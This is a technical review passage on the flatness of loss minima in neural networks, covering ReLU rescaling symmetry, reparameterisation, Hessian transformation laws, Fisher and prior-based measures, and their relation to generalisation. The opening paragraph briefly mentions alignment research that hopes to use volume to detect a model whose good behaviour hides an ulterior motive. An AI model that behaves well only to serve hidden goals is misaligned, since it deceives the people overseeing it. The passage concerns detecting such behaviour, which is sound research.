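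The volume hypothesis also interests researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue their developers' intended goals. Two models can behave identically in training for different reasons, and if the hypothesis held, researchers could compare their volumes to predict which one training is more likely to produce. In a post about their estimator, Scherlis and Belrose speculated that volume might help detect undesired "extra reasoning", such as a model working out whether good behaviour serves some ulterior motive. The basin of attraction would be a better basis for predicting what training produces than the region around the final network. Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating the basin's prior probability from the derivatives of the final parameters with respect to the initial ones.

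## How rescaling and reparameterisation change flatness

The volume and curvature of a low-loss region depend partly on how we write its networks down as lists of numbers. A measure that explains generalisation should depend only on the networks themselves. In 2017, Dinh and colleagues showed that the same function can have a Hessian with modest eigenvalues or enormous ones, depending on which parameters represent it. This is still the best-known objection to flatness as an explanation of generalisation.

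The objection combines two problems that *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) treats separately. The first is symmetry, where two different points in the same parameter space give the same function. The loss function has the same value at both points, but its curvature can differ. The second is reparameterisation, where we describe the same networks in new coordinates, for example by the logarithm of each weight instead of the weight. Each parameter space then has its own loss function, and the curvatures at corresponding points differ.

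Rescaling and reparameterisation are easy to confuse because their algebra is almost the same. But rescaling symmetry is a problem for measuring flatness even in fixed coordinates, because many parameter settings compute the same function but have different Hessians.

### Rescaling a ReLU network

For any positive α, ReLU(αz) = αReLU(z). In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, incoming weights θ₁ and outgoing weights θ₂, changing (θ₁, θ₂) to (αθ₁, θ₂/α) multiplies every hidden activation by α. The outgoing weights cancel that factor, so the output stays the same on every input, and the two networks generalise equally well. The same rescaling works for convolutional layers, and for networks with biases if we also multiply the hidden biases by α.

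The loss is equal at the two points, so L(θ₁, θ₂) = L(αθ₁, θ₂/α). Differentiating both sides twice gives

H at the rescaled point = DHD, where D = diag(α⁻¹I, αI)

The first block of D covers the n₁ weights in θ₁ and the second covers the n₂ weights in θ₂. Rescaling divides the curvature within the first layer by α² and multiplies the curvature within the second by α².

Rescaling can therefore make the largest eigenvalue and the trace of H arbitrarily large at any minimum of the loss where H is nonzero. H has no negative eigenvalues there, so its trace is positive and some diagonal entry γ is positive. If γ belongs to a first-layer weight, it becomes γ/α², which grows without limit as α approaches 0. If it belongs to a second-layer weight, it grows without limit as α increases. The largest eigenvalue is at least as large as any diagonal entry, and the trace is at least as large as the largest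 eigenvalue, so both grow too. A network that generalises well at such a minimum therefore has a rescaled copy that computes the same function but is sharper, by these measures, than any given network that generalises badly.

The worst rise in loss within a ball of radius ρ has the same weakness. If we shrink θ₁ until its length is ρ, the ball includes a point where θ₁ is zero and the network's output no longer depends on its input. The worst rise is then at least as large as the rise at that point. Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar argument for a version of the measure restricted to a random subspace.

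In deeper networks, rescaling can make many of the Hessian's eigenvalues large, so a valley cannot be counted as wide by discounting a few steep directions. In a network with K layers, dividing the weights of every layer except the smallest by β, and multiplying those of the smallest by β^(K−1), increases the curvature everywhere outside the smallest layer by a factor of β². Dinh and colleagues prove that if H has rank r and the smallest layer has m weights, rescaling can push at least r − m eigenvalues above any chosen bound. For example, if the layers have 78,400, 10,000 and 1,000 weights and H has rank 20,000, at least 19,000 eigenvalues can be made this large. Biases can reduce the number, and the theorem guarantees nothing if r is less than m.

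Rescaling can't make a minimum arbitrarily flat, though. If the two layers' blocks of H have traces A and B, the trace after rescaling is A/α² + α²B, which is never less than 2√(AB). *Towards Theoretically Understanding Why SGD Generalizes Better Than ADAM in Deep Learning* (2020) adds that rescaling whole layers can't change the ratio between two eigenvalues within one layer. It concludes that some sharp minima can be rescaled into flat ones and others can't, so the distinction between sharp and flat still means something. This is a fair point about the trace and the largest eigenvalue, because rescaling can't make a minimum very flat if its sharpness has a high lower bound. The argument about ratios is weaker, because ReLU networks also allow a different α for each hidden unit, which changes the relative curvatures within a layer.

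The proof of the volume theorem starts with a small cube around the minimum, inside the low-loss region and away from θ₁ = 0. Rescaling stretches n₁ of the cube's sides by a factor of α and shrinks the other n₂ by the same factor. This gives a box with α^(n₁−n₂) times the volume and the same losses inside. If n₁ and n₂ differ, a suitable α makes this volume as large as we like. If they are equal, the volume stays the same, but a large enough α moves the box so that it no longer overlaps the cube. Repeating this step gives infinitely many boxes that don't overlap, and the boxes for intermediate values of α connect them.

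The low-loss region therefore has infinite volume around every minimum where neither layer is zero. All these minima are equally flat by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's original definition.

### The valley ab = 1

For the two-parameter loss L = ½(ab − 1)², curvature varies without limit across the minima, even though every minimum has the same infinite low-loss region. The Hessian's only nonzero eigenvalue on the curve ab = 1 is a² + b². The table again uses a threshold of ε = 0.005.

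| Minimum (a, b) | pdet H | Width of the low-loss strip | Length of curve per unit of log a | Area per unit of log a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.141 | 1.41 | 0.2 |
| (10, 0.1) | 100.01 | 0.020 | 10.0 | 0.2 |
| (100, 0.01) | 10,000 | 0.002 | 100 | 0.2 |

All three minima compute the same function, but the pseudo-determinant, a² + b², is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). Its value at one point is therefore not a property of the function. A network that computes a different function and has a pseudo-determinant of 50 would count as sharper than the first of these minima and flatter than the second. Damping the Hessian by adding cI doesn't help much, because the determinant becomes c(a² + b² + c). With c = 0.01, this is 0.0201 at (1, 1) and 1.0002 at (10, 0.1).

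The last column matches the earlier integral along this curve. The strip narrows exactly as fast as the curve lengthens, so each unit of log a contributes the same area, 2√(2ε), and the total area diverges.

All scales α contribute equal volume per unit of log α only because the hidden unit has one incoming and one outgoing weight. With ten incoming weights and one outgoing weight, the volume per unit of log α is proportional to α⁹. Almost all of the raw volume then lies at extreme rescalings, far from the networks that training normally produces.

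One response, taken by Miyagawa (2026) in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, is to remove the rescaling symmetry before measuring flatness. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) cites recent work arguing that transformers have a richer set of symmetries than rescaling alone.

### Changing the coordinates

Now suppose an invertible smooth map takes θ to new coordinates ψ, and let J be its Jacobian, the matrix with entries ∂ψᵢ/∂θⱼ. A small step dψ corresponds to dθ = J⁻¹dψ. Substituting this into ½dθᵀH dθ gives the Hessian in the new coordinates:

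H_new = J⁻ᵀHJ⁻¹, and so det H_new = det H / (det J)²

Away from a minimum, the Hessian in the new coordinates has another term containing the second derivatives of the map. This term is proportional to the gradient, so it is zero at a minimum.

This law agrees with the volume formula, because the map multiplies both small volumes and 1/√det H by |det J|. The determinant therefore measures volume correctly in both coordinate systems, although the volumes differ.

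Suppose a loss with one parameter has minima at θ = 1 and θ = 2, both with curvature 1. If we use ψ = θ³ instead, J is 3 at the first minimum and 12 at the second, so the curvatures become 1/9 and 1/144. The second minimum is now 16 times flatter than the first. Dinh and colleagues also construct maps that stretch space only inside a small ball around a chosen minimum, which changes the flatness of that minimum alone. Ranking minima by determinant therefore means little without some reason to prefer one set of coordinates.

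Unlike rival measures such as the trace, the determinant ranks Hessians in the same order after any linear reparameterisation, because J is the same everywhere and every determinant changes by the same factor. For example, the Hessians diag(100, 0.01) and diag(2, 2) have traces of 100.01 and 4, and determinants of 1 and 4. Multiplying the first coordinate by 10 and dividing the second by 10 turns them into diag(1, 1) and diag(0.02, 200). This reverses the order of the traces, which become 2 and 200.02, but leaves the determinants unchanged.

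The determinant of a ReLU network's Hessian at a minimum is always zero. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the loss is constant along every symmetry direction, which forces the Hessian to have zero eigenvalues. The transformation law then reduces to 0 = 0, so we need the pseudo-determinant instead.

The effect of a reparameterisation on the pseudo-determinant does not depend on det J alone. The proof for determinants uses det(AB) = det A × det B, and *Cauchy-Binet for Pseudo-Determinants* notes that this rule fails for pseudo-determinants even when the matrices are diagonal. The linear map above has det J = 1, but it changes diag(1, 0) to diag(0.01, 0) and diag(0, 1) to diag(0, 100). Two minima with these Hessians have equal pseudo-determinants before the map, but their pseudo-determinants differ by a factor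 of 10,000 after it.

The correct law needs one more number. Let s be the factor by which J stretches volumes within the zero-eigenvalue directions. Then

pdet H_new = pdet H × s² / (det J)²

If a reparameterisation with Jacobian J multiplies the valley's extent by s, it multiplies the cross-section by |det J|/s, so the volume changes by a factor of |det J|. Measuring only the cross-section omits s, which depends on the valley's direction.

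The same formula applies to the rescaling symmetry. The map that takes (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) has Jacobian diag(10, 0.1), whose determinant is 1. It multiplies the squared length of the flat direction (1, −1) by 50.005, so the pseudo-determinant rises from 2 to 2 × 50.005 = 100.01, as in the table.

Some common training methods change coordinates in this way. Weight normalisation, for instance, replaces a weight vector w with a length g and a vector v, so that w = gv/|v|. The length of v has no effect on the network, but multiplying v by α divides every curvature with respect to v by α². If the Hessian with respect to v has 100 nonzero eigenvalues, making v ten times longer divides their product by 10²⁰⁰. Dinh and colleagues conclude that, in these coordinates, every minimum has equivalent copies whose nonzero eigenvalues are as large or as small as we like, without the lower limit that applied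 to layer rescaling.

### Whether training reaches extreme rescalings

Wu and colleagues reply to Dinh and colleagues, in essence, that extreme rescaled copies of a network, such as one with a layer multiplied by a million, exist but never arise in practice, because training starts from weights near zero and ends at solutions with small weights.

*Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* (2020) explains that gradient flow in ReLU networks keeps the differences between the layers' squared norms constant, so layers that start near zero stay balanced. In the valley ab = 1, the pseudo-determinant is a² + b². If a² − b² starts at c, then the identity (a² + b²)² = (a² − b²)² + 4a²b² gives a pseudo-determinant of √(c² + 4) at the end of training. Small starting weights therefore lead to a pseudo-determinant close to 2. For example, starting at (0.1, 0) gives 2.00003, while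 starting at (10, 0) gives 100.02.

*Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018) tested the balancing effect on a three-layer ReLU network with 1,000 training examples. With small initial weights and small steps, the ratios between the layers' squared norms approached 1.

SGD can balance a network even after an unbalanced start. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) shows that, under a rescaling symmetry, SGD moves towards the point where the gradient noise in the two layers is equal. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) extends this to a wider class of symmetries. In experiments in *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021), artificially rescaled networks also returned quickly to a more typical flatness when training continued.

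According to *Noise Balance*, gradient descent with added random noise instead diffuses along the valley without ever settling. We should expect this from sampling by volume, since the valley has the same area at every scale. The training process that best fits the volume hypothesis therefore does reach extreme rescalings, unless a prior or weight decay prevents this.

The reply therefore holds for networks trained in much the same way, but it makes flatness partly a measure of the training process. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) studies a solvable model whose minima include arbitrarily sharp ones. SGD always selects the same sharpness, but whether it appears to favour flat minima depends on how unevenly the effective label noise is spread across directions. In that model, a difference in sharpness could come from label noise alone and be unrelated to how well the network generalises.

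Trained networks aren't always balanced. Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, rebalanced trained networks and compared Hessian-based uncertainty estimates before and after. Rebalancing barely changed the estimates for ResNets, which contain normalisation layers. But in a plain convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it reduced the calibration error (the typical mismatch between confidence and accuracy) from 0.248 to 0.130, so ordinary training had evidently left that network poorly scaled.

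Wu and colleagues' own argument has a gap as well. They measure a function's complexity by how fast its output changes with its input. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, they bound this by the curvature with respect to the hidden biases plus a term for the size of the incoming weights, and argue that the curvature term dominates when the weights are small. For a single active unit aReLU(bx + c), where c is now a bias, the bound is

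2(ab)² ≤ a⁴ + b⁴

The curvature term is a⁴. If the weights are balanced, the two terms on the right side of the bound are equal, however small the weights are. The curvature term dominates only if a is much larger than b, and then the bound is very loose. At (a, b) = (10, 0.1), for example, the bound is about 10,000 for a quantity whose actual value is 2. Wu and colleagues leave deeper networks to future work.

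### The comparison with gradients

Granziol objects that the rescaling argument against the Hessian would also apply to the gradient, because rescaling changes the gradient too. In a linear network with three weights, multiplying one weight by α and dividing another by α can make the gradient arbitrarily large and turn it towards the axis of a single weight. Dinh and colleagues themselves prove that rescaling makes the gradient of a ReLU network's loss unbounded. Yet gradient descent finds good solutions, and nobody changes the parameterisation during training.

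Rescaling the weights can change the gradient of the loss without changing the network's output. For example, in a network with output ab and target 1, setting a = b = 0.949 gives an output of 0.9 and a gradient of length 0.134. Multiplying a by 10 and dividing b by 10 leaves the output at 0.9 but increases the gradient's length to 0.949, nearly all of it in the direction of b.

Granziol is right that a quantity can depend on the coordinates and still be useful, but gradients and flatness have different uses. Gradient descent needs only a direction in which the loss falls, and the gradient provides one at every rescaled copy of the network. Researchers compare the flatness of two trained networks to predict which will do better on new data, but they don't compare gradients for this purpose. Bad scaling also hurts gradient descent, since the largest stable step is 1 at (1, 1) but only 0.02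 at (10, 0.1).

The reply therefore shows that flatness could be informative about generalisation in a fixed parameterisation, but whether it is must be tested by experiment. Granziol's experiments gave evidence against this. In one, an image classifier generalised better than its SGD-trained counterpart, even though its largest Hessian eigenvalue was more than 30 times higher.

### What a prior changes

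Dinh and colleagues suspect that the trouble comes from turning a Bayesian argument into a claim about flatness. The KL divergence between two distributions over the parameters doesn't change with the coordinates, but flatness does. Measuring a region's size by its probability under a prior should therefore help. This does make the size finite for the valley ab = 1, as calculated earlier, because the density of a standard Gaussian prior at (10, 0.1) is only about e⁻⁴⁹ times its density at (1, 1).

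A prior also corrects for reparameterisation if we transform it along with the parameters. Its density then falls wherever volumes grow, so the probability of each region stays the same. Smith and Le make this argument in reply to Dinh and colleagues. In their formula for the evidence, each eigenvalue appears only in a ratio with the prior's precision, so the effect of rescaling the parameters cancels out.

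Rescaling a network's weights from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) leaves the coordinate system unchanged, so the prior doesn't change to compensate. As Granziol notes, the regularisation strength is typically fixed during training, so rescaling can still change the measured flatness. It doesn't affect the exact evidence, which integrates over the whole valley of equivalent networks. But the Laplace approximation uses the Hessian at a single point. Smith and Le acknowledge in a footnote that their approximation can change with the parameterisation even though the evidence itself can't.

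Rescaling can cause large errors in the approximate log evidence. Pal and Rai made 20 rescaled copies of one network trained on clothing images, all with the same outputs up to rounding error. The approximate log evidence varied by 34,700 nats between copies, even though they chose the best prior precision for each. They also compared two CIFAR-10 networks, with hidden layers of 64 and 128 units. After balancing, the evidence favoured the narrower network by 12,400 nats. When they rescaled the wider network only mildly and the narrower one strongly, the evidence favoured the wider network in all 400 comparisons.

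The total prior probability of a function, summed over all the parameter settings that produce it, is safer to use than local flatness because rescaling a trained network cannot change it. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* reports that the logarithm of this probability correlated with test error even when rescaling had eliminated the correlation between test error and local flatness.

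The total still depends on the prior. In the two-parameter network, an output of 1 is 3.7 times as probable as an output of 2 if both weights have a standard deviation of 1. The ratio is 76 if the standard deviation is 0.5, and 1.17 if it is 10.

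## Flatness measures that survive a change of coordinates

An eigenvalue of the Hessian has units of loss per squared distance, but parameter space has no natural unit of distance. Most proposed fixes define one using an explicit metric, a prior distribution or the sizes of the weights.

### An explicit metric

A metric is a positive-definite matrix G that sets the squared length of a small step v to vᵀGv, and it can vary from point to point. Ordinary distance corresponds to G = I. Kristiadi and colleagues propose replacing H with G⁻¹H. In new coordinates with Jacobian J, G becomes J⁻ᵀGJ⁻¹, just as the Hessian does, because the length of a step has to stay the same. So

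G_new⁻¹H_new = (JG⁻¹Jᵀ)(J⁻ᵀHJ⁻¹) = J(G⁻¹H)J⁻¹

det(G_new⁻¹H_new) = det J × det(G⁻¹H) / det J = det(G⁻¹H)

A change of coordinates doesn't change the eigenvalues of G⁻¹H, so it doesn't change the trace or pseudo-determinant either. If H has full rank, 1/√det(G⁻¹H) is proportional to the volume of the low-loss ellipsoid in the units that G defines.

In the earlier one-parameter example, minima at θ = 1 and θ = 2 both had curvature 1, and switching to ψ = θ³ changed the curvatures to 1/9 and 1/144. If G is 1 in θ, it also becomes 1/9 and 1/144 in ψ, so G⁻¹H is still 1 at both minima. Setting G = 1 in ψ instead makes G⁻¹H equal to 1/9 and 1/144 in every coordinate system. Both measures are invariant, but the minimum at θ = 2 is flatter only when G is 1 in ψ. The comparison therefore depends on the choice of G, which invariance alone doesn't determine.

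Kristiadi and colleagues also say that any metric gives invariance if it transforms correctly. They aim for consistency, not a better predictor of generalisation. In one demonstration, the approximate log evidence of a network was −212.7 in ordinary coordinates and −227.1 after weight normalisation, although the loss was identical. Applying the transformation rules removes the difference.

The metric can determine whether a sharp or a flat minimum is preferable. Shoham and colleagues consider the goal of recovering the best parameters, with error measured by squared Euclidean distance. For a calibrated model without weight decay, under their other conditions, the expected error approaches tr(H⁻¹)/N. This is 0.02/N for a minimum with two eigenvalues of 100, compared with 2/N for one with two eigenvalues of 1, so the sharper minimum is better. People rarely have this goal in deep learning,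 but the example shows that the claim that flat minima are better assumes a metric suited to the task.

A fixed metric also does not correct for rescaling symmetry, a problem Kristiadi and colleagues leave to future work. On the curve ab = 1 with G = I, the trace is still 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). To keep the trace constant along the curve, G has to vary with the weights. For example, G = diag(1/a², 1/b²), which measures distance in the logarithms of the weights, gives a trace of 2 everywhere on the curve.

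### The Fisher matrix

The Fisher information matrix, F, is a popular metric. It measures the size of a step by how much the step changes the network's predictions. For a small step v, ½vᵀFv is approximately the average KL divergence between the predicted probabilities before and after the step. Rescaled copies of a network make identical predictions, so F changes between them exactly as H does. Using F⁻¹H would therefore solve both problems.

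F usually has no inverse, because a step along any rescaling symmetry, such as the curve ab = 1, changes no prediction and so has zero Fisher length however much data there is. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that the Fisher matrix of an overparameterised network is singular and so is not a valid metric.

Leaving out the zero directions can also remove all information about the size of the cross-section from the ratio. For squared loss with unit noise variance, F is the average of ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ, which equals H at a perfect fit. Every remaining eigenvalue of the ratio is then 1, so its pseudo-determinant is 1 and its trace is the rank r. For cross-entropy, F on the training inputs is the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian, so only the other part can move the ratio's eigenvalues away from 1. Shoham and colleagues prove that F and H are also equal on the full data distribution for calibrated networks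 that meet their conditions.

Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, use tr(F⁻¹H) as their measure of sharpness. Their theory assumes that F is positive definite and that the network is overparameterised, which can't both hold for the ReLU network they test. In the experiments they keep only the diagonal entries and add a damping constant c:

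Σᵢ Hᵢᵢ / (Fᵢᵢ + c)

With c = 0.01, this is 1.98 at (1, 1), 1.50 at (10, 0.1) and 1.01 at (100, 0.01), so it is no longer exactly invariant. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is only approximately invariant and attribute this to the need to re-estimate the diagonal after rescaling. But rescaling multiplies Hᵢᵢ and the exact Fᵢᵢ by the same factor, so damping is a more likely cause. Damping the full matrix instead gives Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + c) at a perfect fit under squared loss, which is the soft rank again.

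In their MNIST experiments, the Fisher-based sharpness was nearly proportional to the ordinary trace. For SGD at three batch sizes and for Adam, it was always about 500 times the trace, while the trace itself varied by a factor of about 180. This suggests that the denominator hardly varied. On CIFAR-10, the choice of metric mattered. Adam's solutions had a larger ordinary trace than SGD's (1,158 against 826) but a smaller Fisher-based sharpness (226,738 against 386,247). Kristiadi and colleagues, using Adam's own running averages of squared gradients as the metric, found that Adam's minima were much sharper than SGD's.

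The theoretical case for the Fisher-based measure is also weak. Ahmed and colleagues derive a probability proportional to 1/√det H for each basin, then multiply and divide by √det F to write it in terms of F⁻¹H. They concede that this is only algebra and that the probability depends on H alone. Their generalisation bound has sharpness in a denominator, so it loosens as the minimum gets flatter, although they claim the opposite.

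### A prior as the unit of volume

A prior gives each region a size without measuring distance. That size doesn't depend on the coordinates if we transform the prior along with them. *Hessian based analysis of SGD for Deep Nets* (2019) proves that the KL divergence between two distributions is also invariant, since the factor |det J| cancels in the ratio of their densities.

The objection from reparameterisation does not apply to the quantity that Scherlis and Belrose estimate, because they define their region by the network's outputs and measure it with a prior.

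In practice, though, people tend to keep the prior's formula when they change coordinates, which gives them a different prior. Kristiadi and colleagues describe two common ways of setting up a layer, which both use a Gaussian prior with variance 1/4 when the previous layer has four units. If the weights in one set-up are half those in the other, the two priors have standard deviations of 0.5 and 1 in the same units. With 1,000 weights, a tiny region around zero is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, times less probable under the wider prior. Both probabilities are correct for their respective priors.

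Rescaling symmetry is harder to deal with, because rescaling changes the network's parameters but not the prior. *Normalized Flat Minima* (2019) attributes the scale dependence of earlier flatness measures to implicitly using Gaussian priors with the same variance for every parameter. *Scale-invariant Bayesian Neural Networks with Connectivity Tangent Kernel* (2022) separates the scale of the parameters from their pattern of connections, and builds a prior and posterior that don't change under rescaling. The construction also covers networks with batch normalisation, where weight decay can shrink some weights without affecting the output.

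Another approach treats all rescaled copies of a network as one network before comparing the posterior with the prior. Suppose a prior gives probability 1/4 to each of four parameter settings, and two of them compute the same function. A posterior concentrated on one of those two has a KL divergence of 2 bits from the prior. After merging the two settings, the prior probability of their shared function is 1/2 and the divergence is 1 bit. Merging never increases the divergence, so the resulting PAC-Bayes bound is at least as tight.

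The exact merged divergence is hard to compute for a ReLU network. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) instead minimises an upper bound on it over rescalings, using an algorithm that always finds the best rescaling under standard Gaussian priors. In the valley ab = 1, for example, moving the centre of the posterior from (10, 0.1) to (1, 1) reduces the distance penalty from 50 nats to 1. In the paper's experiments, such optimisation often made vacuous bounds informative. The bound still depends on the starting prior.

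### Curvature relative to the weights

If multiplying a layer by α divides its curvature by α², then multiplying the curvature by the squared size of the weights cancels the effect. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019), in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, define two measures for each layer l in this way,

‖w_l‖² × λₘₐₓ(H_l) and ‖w_l‖² × tr(H_l)

where H_l is the block of the Hessian for that layer's weights. Since there is one value per layer, they suggest taking the sum or maximum to describe a whole network. This leaves out the curvature shared between layers. The measures also mix flatness with weight size. In linear regression, H doesn't depend on the weights, so both measures are just a constant times ‖w‖², the usual ridge penalty.

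Rescaling a single hidden unit can still change both measures. Suppose a layer has two units, each with one incoming weight of 1 and a curvature of 1. Its trace measure is (1 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 4. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged but raises the measure to (100 + 1) × (0.01 + 1) ≈ 102. Petzka and colleagues therefore also propose wⱼᵀHⱼwⱼ for each unit j, where wⱼ contains its incoming weights and Hⱼ is their block of the Hessian. The sum over the units is 2 before and after the rescaling. However, this measure covers only one direction per unit, the one in which all the incoming weights grow or shrink by the same factor.

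Later work by Petzka and colleagues introduced relative flatness, which Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, extend to convolutional networks. For a layer whose units have weight vectors wᵢ, it is

κ = Σᵢⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ) tr(Hᵢⱼ)

where Hᵢⱼ is the block of second derivatives with respect to wᵢ and wⱼ. Taleghani and colleagues consider networks that average their final features over the image before classifying it. If φ is the averaged feature vector, k_t is the filter for class t and p_t is the predicted probability of that class, their measure for one image is

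κ = ‖φ‖² Σ_t ‖k_t‖² p_t(1 − p_t)

This is exact for the last layer and fast to compute. With 50 filters and a batch of 30, it took 0.005 seconds, while a random estimate of the trace with 500 samples took 3.7 seconds.

In the last layer, the measure can change when individual features are rescaled, although Taleghani and colleagues describe it as invariant to rescaling individual neurons. Multiplying one feature by 10 and dividing its filter weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged, but it changes ‖φ‖² and ‖k_t‖² in ways that don't cancel. Their formula also drops the terms with i ≠ j, so its value can change when the same vector is added to every filter, even though the predicted probabilities stay the same. For filters 1 and −1 with equal probabilities and ‖φ‖ = 1, the full sum is 1 and the shortened one is 0.5. Adding 10 to both filters leaves the full sum at 1 but raises the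 shortened one to 50.5.

Taleghani and colleagues also adapt a generalisation bound for relative flatness. The bound assumes that labels are nearly constant over small neighbourhoods of feature space. With m features and N samples, it shrinks as N^(−2/(4+m)), so halving it with 512 features would take about 5 × 10⁷⁷ times as much data.

Adaptive sharpness gives every weight its own unit. *ASAM* (2021) defines it as the worst rise in loss when each weight can move by an amount in proportion to its own size. For small movements, this leads to the adaptive Hessian used by Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*,

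diag(|θ|) H diag(|θ|)

This matrix has the same eigenvalues as G⁻¹H, where G = diag(1/θᵢ²) is the logarithmic metric from before. At every point on the curve ab = 1 with positive weights, it is the 2-by-2 matrix of ones, with eigenvalues 2 and 0. But a weight of exactly zero can't move, so the measure ignores any curvature in that weight's direction.

Cheng and colleagues warn that a scale-invariant measure can still vary under other changes that preserve the network's function, and may not be well posed. For example, splitting a hidden unit into two copies can preserve the function but change the adaptive trace. If each copy receives half the original outgoing weight, the unit's contribution to the trace is halved. If the copies receive 11 and −10 times the original weight, the contribution becomes 121 + 100 = 221 times as large. Rescaling is an even smaller part of the symmetry in transformers.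 In an attention head of dimension 64, multiplying the query matrix by any invertible 64-by-64 matrix and compensating in the key matrix leaves the function unchanged. These transformations have 4,096 degrees of freedom, of which rescaling accounts for only 64.

The Fisher–Rao norm, θᵀFθ, does better in this respect. It measures the size of the weights θ using the Fisher matrix F and needs no inverse. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) uses both the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness because they are invariant to rescaling layers, though the Fisher–Rao norm is invariant only in architectures that meet certain assumptions. The table assumes ReLU layers without biases.

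| Measure | Rescaling a layer | Rescaling one hidden unit | Splitting a unit unevenly | Doubling the last layer of a confident classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared layer norm × trace | Same | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| wⱼᵀHⱼwⱼ, summed over units | Same | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Relative flatness of the last layer | Same | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Trace of the adaptive Hessian | Same | Same | Changes | Changes |
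| Fisher–Rao norm | Same | Same | Same | Changes |

The transformation in the last column changes the loss but leaves every classification the same, and none of the measures accounts for it. For a two-class network whose margin is a single weight, raising the margin from 5 to 10 divides the adaptive curvature by 37. Cheng and colleagues also use a finite-scale version, the average rise in loss when each weight moves by a random multiple of its own size. If that multiple has a standard deviation of 1, the same change in margin increases the average rise from 0.49 to 0.87. Both versions are unaffected by rescaling that preserves the network's function, but the classifier with the larger margin is flatter by the adaptive curvature and sharper by the finite-scale version.

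The soft rank is much less sensitive to rescaling because it counts directions instead of multiplying curvatures. With c = 0.01, it rises only from 0.995 at (1, 1) to 0.9999 at (10, 0.1). Shoham and colleagues add that weight decay penalises extreme rescalings, so a minimum of the regularised loss can't be arbitrarily sharp unless the network makes wrong predictions with arbitrarily high confidence.

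### One value for each family of equivalent networks

Miyagawa treats each set of equivalent parameter settings as one point in a smaller "quotient" space, and defines flatness as the trace of the Hessian there. This trace still depends on how distance is measured in the quotient. For the network with output ab, the quotient has a single coordinate, u = ab. If distance is the change in u, the curvature of ½(u − y)² is 1 for every target y. If distance is the change in log u, the curvature at the minimum is y², which is 1 for a target of 1 and 4 for a target of 2. The method also excludes points such as a = b = 0, where rescaling leaves the parameters unchanged.

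Miyagawa proves that if SGD with batch size B and step size η is stable at a perfect fit, this flatness measure is at most 2B/η. The measure also limits how fast the network's output changes with its input at the training examples. This gives a generalisation bound if new inputs are close enough to the training inputs.

We can also take the smallest value of the ordinary trace over all rescalings. In *Flatness and Generalization*, Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026) use this minimum to ask whether symmetry can make every bad solution look as flat as the best ones. They study two-layer networks Σⱼ aⱼσ(θⱼ · x) in which multiplying the input of σ by α > 0 multiplies its output by αᵏ, where k is 1 for ReLU and 2 for a quadratic. For ReLU, we can rescale each θⱼ to length 1 and adjust aⱼ so that the network computes the same function. If we then multiply θⱼ by α and divide aⱼ by α, unit j contributes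 about ½α² + ½d aⱼ²/α² to the trace for d-dimensional Gaussian inputs. The minimum over α is √d|aⱼ|, so the smallest trace over all rescalings of the network is about √d Σⱼ|aⱼ|.

The labels come from a multi-index model, which means they depend on only a few directions of the input. Vardhan and colleagues call a solution bad if its incoming weights are nearly perpendicular to all those directions. Such a solution fits the training labels through irrelevant features, which requires large outgoing weights. They prove that, with high probability and up to constants and logarithms, the smallest trace a bad solution can have is at least N^(k/(k+1)) times their lower bound for any perfect fit. With N = 10,000 examples, this factor is 100 for ReLU and 464 for a quadratic.

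The rescaling that Dinh and colleagues describe can make any good solution look sharp, but it can't make these bad solutions look as flat as possible.

The result holds only for this kind of bad solution, and it requires Gaussian inputs, as many examples as input dimensions, a width proportional to the number of examples N, and a well-behaved label function. Vardhan and colleagues' proof that all the flattest solutions generalise requires a width of at least 2N. The label noise and the error of the best approximating network must also both be below about 1/√(width × N), which is 0.0006 for a width of 5,000 and 500 examples. Even then, the guaranteed rate can be slow.

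In experiments by Vardhan and colleagues, the flattest solution generalised in most of the cases the theory was meant to cover, but not for ReLU networks learning a function of one direction. Those experiments used five times as many examples as dimensions, so they don't contradict the theorem. Other researchers have constructed flattest solutions that generalise badly, using inputs with only two possible values per coordinate. Vardhan and colleagues argue that such constructions are impossible with Gaussian data. Their theorem concerns the trace, so it doesn't apply to the pseudo-determinant.

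### Invariance and prediction

A measure of the function needs some form of invariance, but a measure can easily be invariant without predicting generalisation. In a ReLU network with L layers and no biases, θ · ∇f = Lf, because multiplying all the weights by 1 + t multiplies the output by (1 + t)ᴸ. For squared loss, the Fisher–Rao norm is therefore L² times the average squared output. At a perfect fit the outputs equal the labels, so every solution of that depth has the same norm, regardless of how well it generalises.

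Adaptive sharpness does vary between perfect fits, but *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested several invariant versions on modern image and language models and found that they didn't correlate well with generalisation.

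## What experiments find about flatness, volume and test error

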